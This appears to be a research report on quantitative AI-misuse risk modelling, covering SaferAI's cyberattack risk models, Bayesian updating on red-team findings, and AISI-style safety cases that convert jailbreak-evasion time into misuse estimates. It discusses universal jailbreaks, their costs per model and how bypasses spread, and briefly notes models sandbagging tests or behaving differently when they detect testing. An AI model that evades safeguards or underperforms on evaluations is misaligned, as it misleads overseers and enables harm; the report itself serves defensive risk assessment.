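The bank could work out what each failure contributed because it had a known total of ten frauds a year to divide among them. Nobody has a count like that for attacks that criminals might carry out with a newly released language model. A quantitative risk model instead combines separate estimates for each step on the way to harm. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a method for building such models in December 2025, along with nine models of cyberattacks. In January 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley proposed another approach that makes more direct use of red-team findings.

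### From a scenario to an annual loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe SaferAI's method in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are plausible, that have often happened before, or that AI seems likely to change.
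2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who get no useful help from AI. This gives the baseline risk.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as test scores, that serve as indirect evidence for the terms of the risk model.
5. Ask experts what value each term would take at different levels of the indicator. The increase over the baseline is the uplift.
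6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a range for the total.

The second step involves a compromise over how finely to divide an attack. Small steps are easier to estimate, and they show where a defender could break the chain. But they can also leave out ways for the attack to succeed. If an expert estimates whether a state's hackers will get into a network by each of three routes, the estimates miss any fourth route, which a single estimate based on past break-ins of every kind would cover. Murray and colleagues split a step until an expert can estimate it, and they leave out steps that an attack could succeed without.

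For deliberate misuse, the calculation is

$$\text{expected annual loss} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

where the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded.

Companies already estimate ordinary cyber risk in much the same way, using Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). Its three main terms are how often attackers try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a success costs. FAIR calls the second term "vulnerability", using the word for a probability rather than a weakness. In their paper on open problems, Jackson and colleagues call FAIR the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk. They also note that FAIR was designed with human attackers in mind, whose abilities change fairly slowly, and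 that it offers no way to trace how a particular AI capability makes a particular attack easier. SaferAI's method keeps FAIR's arithmetic and adds the steps and the link to test scores.

### Three times the loss

Suppose 100 criminal groups each try a certain kind of ransomware attack five times a year. Half of the attempts get into the company's network, 40% of those produce malware that the defences miss, and 25% of those encrypt enough data to extort money. The chance of success is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, so 500 attempts lead to 25 successes. If each success costs the company $1 million, the expected loss is $25 million a year.

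A red team then finds that a new AI system will help with the malware, so the assessor raises the probability of the middle step to 0.6. If the system also lets each group work twice as fast, the number of attempts doubles.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 | 0.05 | $25 million |
| Middle step rises to 0.6 | 500 | 0.075 | $37.5 million |
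| Attempts also double | 1,000 | 0.075 | $75 million |

The uplift is $50 million. Better malware alone would add $12.5 million, and faster work alone would add $25 million. The remaining $12.5 million appears only when both happen, as with the frauds that needed two failures at the bank. A red team that tested only whether the system would help with malware would therefore have missed most of the problem.

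The 0.6 for the middle step in this example is the chance that a criminal group, using whatever help it gets, produces malware that works against a real company. An attack success rate of 60% would instead measure how often the system helped a red team when it tried to get help. SaferAI's method relies on expert judgement to connect the two.

### Asking experts what a test score means

The cyber models use two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, as key risk indicators. Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions, each with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

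Murray and colleagues show an expert one task from a benchmark and ask her to imagine a language model that reliably solves that task and everything easier, but mostly fails at anything harder. They then ask, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and each estimate becomes a point on a curve. When someone tests a new model on the benchmark, an analyst can read the corresponding probability off the curve without asking the experts again.

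The questioning follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first make private estimates and write down their reasons. They then discuss the results as a group, spending most of the time on the largest disagreements, and revise their figures individually without having to reach consensus. For each term, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies within the range, in that order, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

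Monte Carlo simulation then combines the answers. A computer picks a random value for each term from an expert's range, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. If 30% of the results exceed $50 million, the estimated probability that the expected annual loss exceeds $50 million is 30%.

The simulation takes all its values from one expert at a time. Suppose one expert in the ransomware example expects two attempts per group and puts the middle step at 0.2, while another expects eight attempts and puts it at 0.6. Their averages, five attempts and 0.4, give the earlier estimate of $25 million. But the first expert's figures imply $5 million and the second's imply $60 million, for an average of $32.5 million. Averaging each term first would hide the fact that the same expert gave both of the higher values.

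### Benchmarks instead of red-teaming

Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming as a source of key risk indicators, along with incident reports and uplift studies such as the biology trial. They describe red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive options, but they chose benchmarks because red-teaming is slow and expensive, and its results apply to one AI system and are soon out of date. A benchmark is cheap to run on every new language model and gives results on one scale.

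These reasons are sensible, but they concern cost and how long results stay valid, not whether a benchmark score is better evidence about a particular system. A benchmark measures what a language model can do when it complies with requests, while a red team tests what a deployed system will do for someone it should refuse.

The nine cyber models do not estimate the chance that attackers gain access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. They assume complete access, either because attackers have bypassed the safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. SaferAI's earlier pilot study explicitly separated the chance of success given access from the chance of access, and asked the experts only about the first.

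Red-team evidence could help to estimate the second. Suppose that a criminal group completes the malware step 25% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with full access to it. If 40% of groups manage to get past the safeguards and the rest work as before, the average is

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.35$$

Assuming full access would give 0.5. This assumption is nearly true for an open-weight model, since its users can remove the safeguards. For a closed model, it gives the risk that would remain if the safeguards failed completely, which is worth knowing but may be well above the actual risk.

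### The pilot: 25% without AI

The pilot in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) covered one step of one attack, in which a cybercrime group develops and deploys malware against an S&P 500 company. The researchers started from a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. They then showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench tasks, ranging in difficulty from one that took the fastest human team seven minutes to one that took five and a half hours.

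| Help available to the group | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| No language model | 25% |
| The best language models of the time | 30–35% |
| A language model that saturates Cybench | 40–65% |

A benchmark is saturated when the best language models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. If nothing else in the attack changed, the change in the last row would multiply the expected loss by 1.6 to 2.6.

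The evidence behind these figures is thin. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, of whom seven answered every question. The experts had 15 minutes per task, half of it for reading the material and making a first estimate. Two experts misunderstood the question, so the team excluded their answers. The researchers also told everyone the 25% baseline in advance, which made the answers easier to compare but may have kept them closer to 25%. The finding most likely to hold up in a larger study is the first one Murray and colleagues list, that the experts disagreed widely.

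### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the full method to nine scenarios. It grades attackers on a scale from the research institute RAND, from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the most capable states).

| Attacker | Attack | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and business email fraud | 1 |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion with purchased passwords | 1 |
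| OC2 | Phishing and password-stealing software, to gain access to networks | 1 |
| OC3 | Denial of service, which overloads a target's systems | 1 |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or a large company | 2 |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small or a large infrastructure facility | 2 |
| OC5 | Espionage | 1 |

Nine human experts estimated the uplift for only one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts, each with an invented professional profile, and asked one human expert to check the answers for implausible values.

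The best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline in seven of the nine risk models. The estimates were considerably higher still for AI that could do every task in the benchmarks. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase, in proportions that varied between scenarios. AI helped attackers most with getting into a system, running code there and doing the final damage, which are three of the 14 kinds of attacker activity in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue.

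The "seven out of nine" figure is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the team included only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The indicators also fit some scenarios poorly. For example, phishing depends on the ability to deceive people, which neither benchmark tests, so the experts had to infer it from tasks about code.

The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as attempts per year, than for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. The language models gave similar probabilities to the humans but mostly lower quantities, with narrower ranges. These differences are a problem because quantities have no upper limit and can therefore change the total most. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that critics can identify which estimates they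 reject.

### Cybench after saturation

One of SaferAI's criteria for an indicator is that the best language models should still score well below the maximum. The paper presenting the cyber models, published in December 2025, reported a Cybench score of about 60% for Claude 4.5. By April 2026, the top score was close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a run on 35 of the 40 challenges, and *Section 3*, a web summary of its cyber results, reports a score of 100% with one attempt per challenge.

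Weaker language models still have room to improve on these challenges. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 17.5% and 27.5% for four models that had ten attempts at each challenge. The leading models can also be scored in a harder way. *CT0* (2026), a paper on language models for cybersecurity, splits the challenges into 171 guided subtasks and allows one attempt at each on a small budget. The strongest model it compares scores 56.1%. Because these scores count subtasks rather than whole challenges, the experts' old curve doesn't apply to them.

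The pilot's estimate of 40–65%, made about a hypothetical future AI, therefore now applies to language models at the top of Cybench. It may be too low for them, because the experts imagined an AI that would mostly fail at anything harder than the task they were shown. The curve also gives the same estimate for every language model beyond its last point, even if one is much better than another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes such a case, in which nearly saturated benchmarks obscured how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

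The estimate still assumes full access, although Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. A larger problem is that Cybench no longer separates the leading models, so an assessor who wants to compare them needs a new indicator and another round of elicitation. This weakens the argument that benchmarks last longer than red-team results, although Cybench did outlast many individual language models.

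### Updating on a red-team finding

A Bayesian network can take into account evidence about one particular system. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each factor to the factors it influences, with a table of probabilities for every factor. When there is new evidence about one factor, Bayes' rule determines how far to revise the probabilities of the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes such networks for cyber risk, with benchmarks, red-teaming and other evaluations as sources for the probabilities.

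The smallest useful network has two factors: whether attackers can exploit a weakness in the deployed system, and whether the red team reports it. Suppose that an assessor starts with a 10% probability that the weakness is exploitable. The red team would report it 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't, perhaps because a judge makes mistakes or because the test version lacks a filter. After a positive finding,

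$$P(\text{exploitable} \mid \text{finding}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31$$

and after a clean result the probability is $0.02 / 0.74$, or about 3%.

Even after a positive finding, the weakness is more likely to be harmless than exploitable. Among 100 such cases, 10 weaknesses are exploitable, and the red team reports 8 of them. It also reports 18 of the 90 harmless ones. False reports outnumber correct ones because harmless weaknesses are so much more common.

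If the team checks findings by reading the output and repeating the attack on the deployed system, and this cuts false reports from 20% to 1%, a positive finding raises the probability to about 90%. Improving detection from 80% to 100% without reducing false reports would raise it only to 36%. For a clean result, improving detection matters more than reducing false reports, because the result's reliability depends mainly on how many real weaknesses the testers miss.

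The revised probability can go straight into the ransomware calculation. Suppose that the middle step is 0.6 if the weakness is exploitable and 0.4 if it isn't:

| Evidence | Probability that the weakness is exploitable | Middle step | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 0.42 | $26.3 million |
| Positive finding | 31% | 0.46 | $28.8 million |
| Clean result | 3% | 0.41 | $25.3 million |

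Moving the middle step all the way to 0.6, and the loss to $37.5 million, would treat the finding as certain.

This calculation depends on the 80% detection rate and the 20% false-positive rate, which red-team reports don't normally include. An organisation could estimate both by planting known weaknesses in some test systems and none in others, then counting what the testers report. Repeating a red-team test helps less than the formula suggests. A second positive finding would raise the probability from 31% to 64% if it were independent of the first, but the same testers using the same faulty judge may well repeat the same mistake.

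### Two approaches side by side

The paper on open problems came out of a workshop with 22 experts. In it, Jackson and colleagues compare the SaferAI and Berkeley proposals. Several of them worked on one of the proposals, so they know both well but aren't neutral.

| | SaferAI | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| What the model represents | One attack at a time, step by step | The factors that together determine whether a threat crosses a threshold |
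| Typical result | A range for expected annual damage | The probability of crossing the threshold |
| Defences | Built into the assumptions about the target | Separate factors in the network |
| Red-team findings | Possible in principle, but not used so far | Among the intended inputs |
| Main difficulty | A few scenarios have to stand for many | The tables grow quickly, and the network can't contain loops |

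The tables grow because a factor with three yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for eight combinations, and one with eight influences needs them for 256. Because loops aren't allowed, a standard network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

The two methods are more alike than they appear in the table, since SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network to combine its estimates, with simple rules for steps that must all succeed and for alternative routes. In practice, they use different evidence. SaferAI's curves give an estimate for any language model with a benchmark score, while a network like the one above can revise the estimate for a single product after a red team has tested it. An assessor could use the curves to set a starting probability and the network to update it.

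The workshop participants leaned towards using several risk models instead of looking for the best one. One model might estimate the annual damage at $20 million and another at $200 million, but if the same one of three defences reduces it most in both, that is enough to choose a defence. Matching results are reassuring only if the models are reasonably independent, because two models that rely on the same benchmark and the same few experts could easily contain the same mistake.

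### How far to trust the estimates

The numbers can be criticized as educated guesses. In the small-company ransomware model, SaferAI's baseline for running code on the victim's machines is 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%, and SaferAI notes that the source material is weak. That range alone could change the expected loss by a factor of 4.5.

Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who disputed all three. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small. The expert knew in advance that some values might be false, and the published log includes only his comments on the falsified ones, so readers can't tell how readily he would dispute a genuine estimate. His objections were also mild in places, and when the team raised a probability from 70% to 90%,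 he wrote only that the figures felt "a little high".

They also argue that a number is easier to prove wrong than a word like "significantly". This is a good reason to write estimates down, but it doesn't make a total built from them accurate. SaferAI concedes this when it advises against relying on the exact figures.

Using language models as experts makes elicitation cheaper, but agreement with people is limited evidence that the models are right. In SaferAI's tests, the simulated experts closely matched one of two human groups. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which develops a way to evaluate simulated panels, cites an earlier study whose simulated ratings correlated only moderately with human ones. Jackson and colleagues add that asking language models to estimate the risk from language models is somewhat circular.

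Dependence between steps is a more technical problem, which the method partly solves. Suppose that an attack has three steps, and that attackers have an 80% chance of completing each step with a good AI system and a 20% chance with a poor one. If we don't know which kind they have and consider both equally likely, each step has an average probability of 50%. Multiplying these averages gives a 12.5% chance of completing all three steps, but the true chance is 26%, the average of 51.2% for the good system and 0.8% for the poor one.

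Because SaferAI asks for the probability of each step *given* that the earlier ones succeeded, the multiplication can still be correct. In this example, the experts would have to answer 50%, 68% and 76%, since early success suggests that the attackers have the good system. It is doubtful that people adjust their answers by the right amount. SaferAI's models also omit some links, such as the one between the number of attackers and their chance of success. If easier attacks attracted another 50 groups, the $37.5 million in the earlier example would become $56 million.

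Nine scenarios also can't cover every kind of attack. Murray and colleagues say wholly new kinds will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be true of a typical year's losses, but it is less reassuring about rare disasters, which they say need separate models. Within a scenario, analysts often add a "leak" term for routes to success they haven't modelled, but SaferAI sets it to zero for simplicity.

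Workshop participants suggested that many current methods give a lower bound on risk for this reason. "Lower bound" describes the methods' coverage of scenarios better than their totals. The total for any one scenario could be too high or too low, since assuming that every attacker has full access to AI and that defenders won't adapt pushes the estimate up. Red-teaming can at least reveal some of the missing routes, because each new kind of failure it finds may warrant a new branch.

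Validation remains the weakest point because there is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes to check the risk models against. Jackson and colleagues recommend varying each input to see which ones change the result, but a risk model can give stable results and still be wrong. If testers fail to bring out a language model's full ability, or if it deliberately performs badly on tests, the risk estimate for every scenario that uses its score will be too low.

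SaferAI plans to publish predictions before uplift studies and compare them with the results. This comparison would test individual terms. The studies would have to be larger than the biology trial to tell most predictions apart, because that trial could have detected only a very large effect.

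## Turning safeguard tests into estimates of misuse

The last section corrected for safeguards by assuming that 40% of criminal groups get past them and the rest get no help. In practice, many safeguards mostly slow people down. A persistent user may take an afternoon or a month to get an answer, and the safeguard's effect on risk depends on how much work the answer saves her and how long she will keep trying.

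In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) treat a red-team result as a measure of how much time safeguards add for a would-be misuser, and then estimate how many misusers would spend that time. Their example is a hypothetical developer that runs an AI assistant on its own servers and can therefore change the safeguards at any time. Half of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

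### Three curves

The method covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice who works for more than two weeks towards some large-scale harm has made an "attempt". Clymer and colleagues describe attempts with three curves:

- The safeguard evasion cost curve relates the time someone spends getting round the safeguards to the number of harmful requests she gets answered.
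- The time-cost curve relates the time a novice puts into an attempt to the probability that it succeeds.
- The willingness-to-pay distribution shows how long novices will go on before they give up. They pay in time.

Only the first curve comes from red-teaming. Specialists in the threat write a list of harmful requests that covers the stages of an attempt to cause harm. Each tester then tries to get the assistant, with its safeguards in place, to answer the requests in any order. The developer grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the assistant would give without safeguards. The developer then plots each tester's grades against the hours spent, combines the testers' curves, and extends the trend beyond the end of the test. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a similar curve, which plots success against the number of attempts instead of the hours spent.

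Account bans are hard to test this way because a tester who keeps getting banned can do little testing. Clymer and colleagues keep the account open, tell the tester when the system would have banned her, and add hours to her total. A second red team works out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks.

The time-cost curve comes in three versions. Experts estimate the one for novices with no assistant, and use tests of dangerous capabilities to estimate the one for an unguarded assistant. The guarded version follows by calculation. Imagine a novice who makes ten useful requests a day to an unguarded assistant, so that 300 requests take her 30 days. If the red-team results imply that evading the safeguards for 300 requests takes another 30 days, then on day 60 a guarded user has the chance of success that an unguarded user has on day 30. In symbols,

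$$p_{\text{guarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where $r$ is the number of requests, $Q$ is the number a novice makes per day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the time she spends evading safeguards to get $r$ of them answered.

### A thousand attempts a year

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 novices a year attempt the same kind of attack. Each spends one month getting around the safeguards, and after that the assistant answers freely.

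| Time they will spend | People | Chance with no assistant | Chance with an unguarded assistant | Chance with a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 500 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 400 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 100 | 1% | 3% | 2.9% |
| **Expected successes** | 1,000 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 4.9 |

The last row shows the number of people in each group times their chance of success, summed across the groups. For the guarded assistant, that is $400 \times 0.005 + 100 \times 0.029 = 4.9$. The unguarded assistant's uplift is 6.1 successes a year over the baseline of 1.4, and the safeguards reduce that uplift to 3.5.

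The safeguards prevent 2.6 successes, 2.0 of them in the three-month group. The most patient people lose one month in twelve, which has little effect on them.

The general formula is

$$U = a D \int_0^\infty \left[p_{\text{guarded}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\right] f(t)\, dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the expected damage from each success, and $f$ is the willingness-to-pay distribution. (Clymer and colleagues' equation for the risk without an assistant prints the unguarded curve, evidently by mistake, since they define the other one just above it.)

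Making the safeguards slower to evade has diminishing returns. If a user facing no safeguards has a 2.8% chance of success after ten months and 2.7% after nine, a two-month delay reduces the uplift to 1.8, but a third month only reduces it to 1.7. By then the assistant doesn't help anyone in the first two groups, and all of the remaining uplift comes from people who have a year. The formula also needs a small correction, because it gives the three-month group no chance of success when evasion takes three months. Those people would do without the assistant and keep their 0.1% chance.

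A safeguard holds back patient people more if they have to spend time evading it on every request rather than only once. Suppose each hour of useful help takes another hour of evasion, so everyone gets half as much help in the time they have. If the chances of success without safeguards are 0.04% after half a month, 0.3% after six weeks and 2% after six months, the expected number of successes is 3.4 and the uplift is 2.0. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a tester's tenth answer took as long as the first, which the total time alone doesn't show.

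The calculation also works backwards. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces the method, addresses what threshold a developer should set on a measure of its safeguards for a given level of risk. In the invented case, a developer that will accept four extra successes a year needs safeguards that take a month to evade, while a developer that will accept only two needs safeguards that take about two months. Converting an attack success rate into a risk limit this way also requires an estimate of how long people keep trying.

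### The safety case

The method fills a gap in AISI's earlier advice. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which people they must stop.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop the system from giving harmful help, some keep certain people away from the system altogether, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
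3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming, and have outsiders produce the evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since people will find new ways round the safeguards.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

The fifth step is where a developer needs some way to decide what "good enough" means. Clymer and colleagues propose a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Condensed, theirs runs as follows:

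1. The assistant could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
2. The requests in the test are representative of those that novices on this route would make.
3. The testers are at least as able, well equipped and motivated as the novices.
4. The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the deployed ones, and the model behaves the same way in both places.
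5. The uplift model doesn't understate the risk that the test results imply.
6. The developer will notice if the risk is rising and correct it before it passes the threshold.
7. Therefore the risk stays below the threshold for as long as the safeguards stay in place.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For several of them, though, the only evidence on offer is "expert assessment".

### Requests, testers and safeguards

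The second premise is easiest to defend when there are few ways to cause a harm. If there are hundreds, no list can cover them all. Some requests may also be too dangerous to show to testers. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing harms that should be especially easy to get help with, such as those closest to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with these, they probably can't get help with the rest. Clymer and colleagues would also keep the list from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to it.

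This premise matters a great deal because the differences between subjects are large. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the AISI team, reports that getting round one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Improvements in one subject may also not carry over to others. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects. For biology, an expert found ten on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

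The testers' skill changes the measured effort of an attack just as much. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 random combinations of known methods (1.8%) were universal, compared with 231 of the 500 (46%) that an experienced red-teamer put together. A developer who tested only random combinations would have greatly overestimated the effort a skilled attacker would need.

Motivation is harder to check. An employee who owns shares in the company has a reason not to find a vulnerability that would delay a release, and any tester may get bored after a few weeks. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with no stake in the company, paying them bonuses for evading the safeguards, dropping the weakest performers, and running a public bounty alongside. Testers could use anything a novice could, including other AI models and methods sold on the black market. These measures work well for comparing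 one tester with one novice, but less well for comparing a few dozen testers with everyone who uses the product, because any user can post what she finds.

The fourth premise has a problem. In deployment, the hypothetical developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered methods. In the test, it also updates them after every three successful requests, which makes the tested safeguards stronger than the deployed ones. Clymer and colleagues consider this acceptable because, in their example, experts judge that a novice gains nothing extra from getting more than three answers a day. But a novice who finds a way past the safeguards could ask 90 questions before the next update, save the answers and work through them over the next month. The novice couldn't anticipate every problem, so these answers would be less useful than 90 given one at a time, but probably more useful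 than three.

The model might also refuse requests in a test that it would comply with in real use. Clymer and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because a model would need some motive for helping novices cause mass harm, and partly because models at the time didn't seem able to deceive testers reliably. The second reason has held up less well, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use.

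### When everyone has the same bypass

The invented case has so far assumed that each novice spends a month getting past the safeguards herself. If one person finds a universal jailbreak and publishes it, the others can skip that month, and the uplift rises from 3.5 back towards 6.1. This can happen within hours, even if the safeguard withstood 1,000 hours of testing.

Clymer and colleagues reply that the harm isn't immediate, because a novice still needs weeks or months of work after the safeguards fail. They simulated novices using an assistant and starting attempts at random times, with a universal jailbreak appearing partway through. The risk took about three months to pass the threshold. The developer in their example gives itself one month to respond, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. With the invented figures, a month at the rate expected without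 safeguards would add roughly 0.2 successes.

The three-month estimate comes from example settings, so another kind of attack could give a very different answer. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is far too slow if a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem.

The simulation also assumes that the number and timing of attempts stay the same after the jailbreak appears, but news of a working method might attract people who would otherwise never have tried. The developer's month to respond starts only when it learns of the jailbreak. To find out early, it would keep the red team working throughout deployment, pay for reports of jailbreaks, and buy jailbreaks on black markets when they are cheap enough for a novice to buy. These measures would not reliably catch a small group that keeps its method secret, but that method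 would make misuse easier for only a few people.

Automation may make jailbreaking easier even without a leak. In February 2026, AISI announced on its blog an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A red-team estimate made the month before would have been out of date, which is a reason to test continuously, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, rather than rely on any single result.

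### The people the model leaves out

The model excludes skilled attackers by definition. Clymer and colleagues deal with them through the first premise, which relies on experts to judge from capability tests that the assistant could meaningfully help only novices. That may be right for some harms, because an expert already knows much of what a novice has to ask.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives some reason for doubt. He estimates the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, with and without AI that can coach people through laboratory work and planning. In his estimates, AI raises the share of people who could do the laboratory work from about 1% to 11% among those with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and from about 20% to 40% among those with a laboratory biology PhD. The proportional gain is smaller for the PhDs, but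 he also judges that, before AI, each of them is about ten times as likely to attempt an attack as someone in the bachelor's group. A safety case for skilled attackers would need its own curves.

Righetti's figures also conflict with the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed. He expects AI coaching to double the rate at which the graduates try, presumably because more people attempt a task that looks feasible. If the guarded assistant in the invented case doubled the number of attempts, there would be 9.8 successes a year and the uplift would be 8.4, more than the unguarded assistant's original uplift of 6.1.

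Misusers can also switch products. The model's baseline is a world without the assistant, but that world may contain a rival assistant that is just as capable and much easier to misuse. Timm and colleagues tested the leading models of four companies in July 2026. They estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They caution that these figures assume an attacker who has their tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as absolute costs. If a rival is that easy to misuse, strengthening one assistant's safeguards protects the public less than the model implies, though it still reduces that developer's own contribution to misuse.

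### How long would they keep trying?

How long people would keep trying before giving up is the hardest input to observe. Few people have ever attempted this kind of harm, those who gave up early seldom tell anyone, and red teams can't measure how long a real attacker would persist. Clymer and colleagues rely on surveys of experts, and the result is sensitive to the experts' answers. Moving 100 of the hypothetical novices from the one-month group to the twelve-month group raises the uplift with safeguards from 3.5 to 5.4, even though the assistant is unchanged.

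They accept this, calling theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They recommend erring on the side of caution with each input, but warn that evaluations can become so cautious that they raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. Assuming a high number of patient people makes this problem especially bad, because a one-off delay hardly affects them.

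Superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, may be better people to ask than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted the result of the laboratory trial with novices more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. The forecasters also thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. They evidently expected other obstacles to stop many of the people AI helps in the laboratory.

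### Use with real data

No developer or institute appears to have published an assessment that uses measurements of how hard safeguards are to evade as inputs to the uplift model. No title on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 refers to one. This is weak evidence, since a post could include such an assessment without mentioning it in the title, and a developer might do the work privately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no numerical thresholds for safeguards in the Anthropic policy it reviewed. Under that policy, red-teamers were to show that misusers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. A developer has little reason to calculate a figure when there is no numerical threshold to compare it with.

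*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) addresses a narrower question than the method does: whether an extra safeguard on a biology assistant adds anything to those the model's provider already has in place. In two setups using an Opus model, the assistant seemed to block selectively, but the provider's own safeguards accounted for this. The extra safeguards changed the results by −4.3 and 0.0 points. The paper does not claim a reduction in biological risk.

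Real data exist for both halves of the calculation. On the difficulty of an attack, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies puts the times at about ten minutes and more than seven hours. AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested by then, and Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric".

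On the risk side, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked experts about scenarios much like the three columns of the invented case. The summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers 46 experts, who estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths:

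| Scenario | Median estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

Together, AI safeguards and DNA screening remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The table can't show how much of that is due to the safeguards, because DNA screening would help even if every safeguard failed. The estimates are forecasts about safeguards in general and aren't based on a red team's results for a particular system. Righetti's own figures for a lone attacker are 0.15% a year at baseline (90% range 0.02–1.4%) and 1.0% with unguarded AI coaching (90% range 0.15–13%).

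Joining the halves would be difficult because the seven hours were an expert's, while the estimate needs a novice's time. Seven hours is about a twentieth of a working month. As a one-off delay in the invented case, it would reduce the uplift from 6.1 to about 6.0, so AISI's fortyfold improvement would barely affect the result. A novice might need 20 times as long, or about a working month, and might never succeed without a published method to copy. The safety case allows a developer to use the expert's time as a cautious stand-in for the novice's, but this makes good safeguards look nearly worthless. A better estimate would require giving novices and experts the same list of requests, with harmless substitutes where necessary, and timing both groups.

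## Checking predicted harms against incidents

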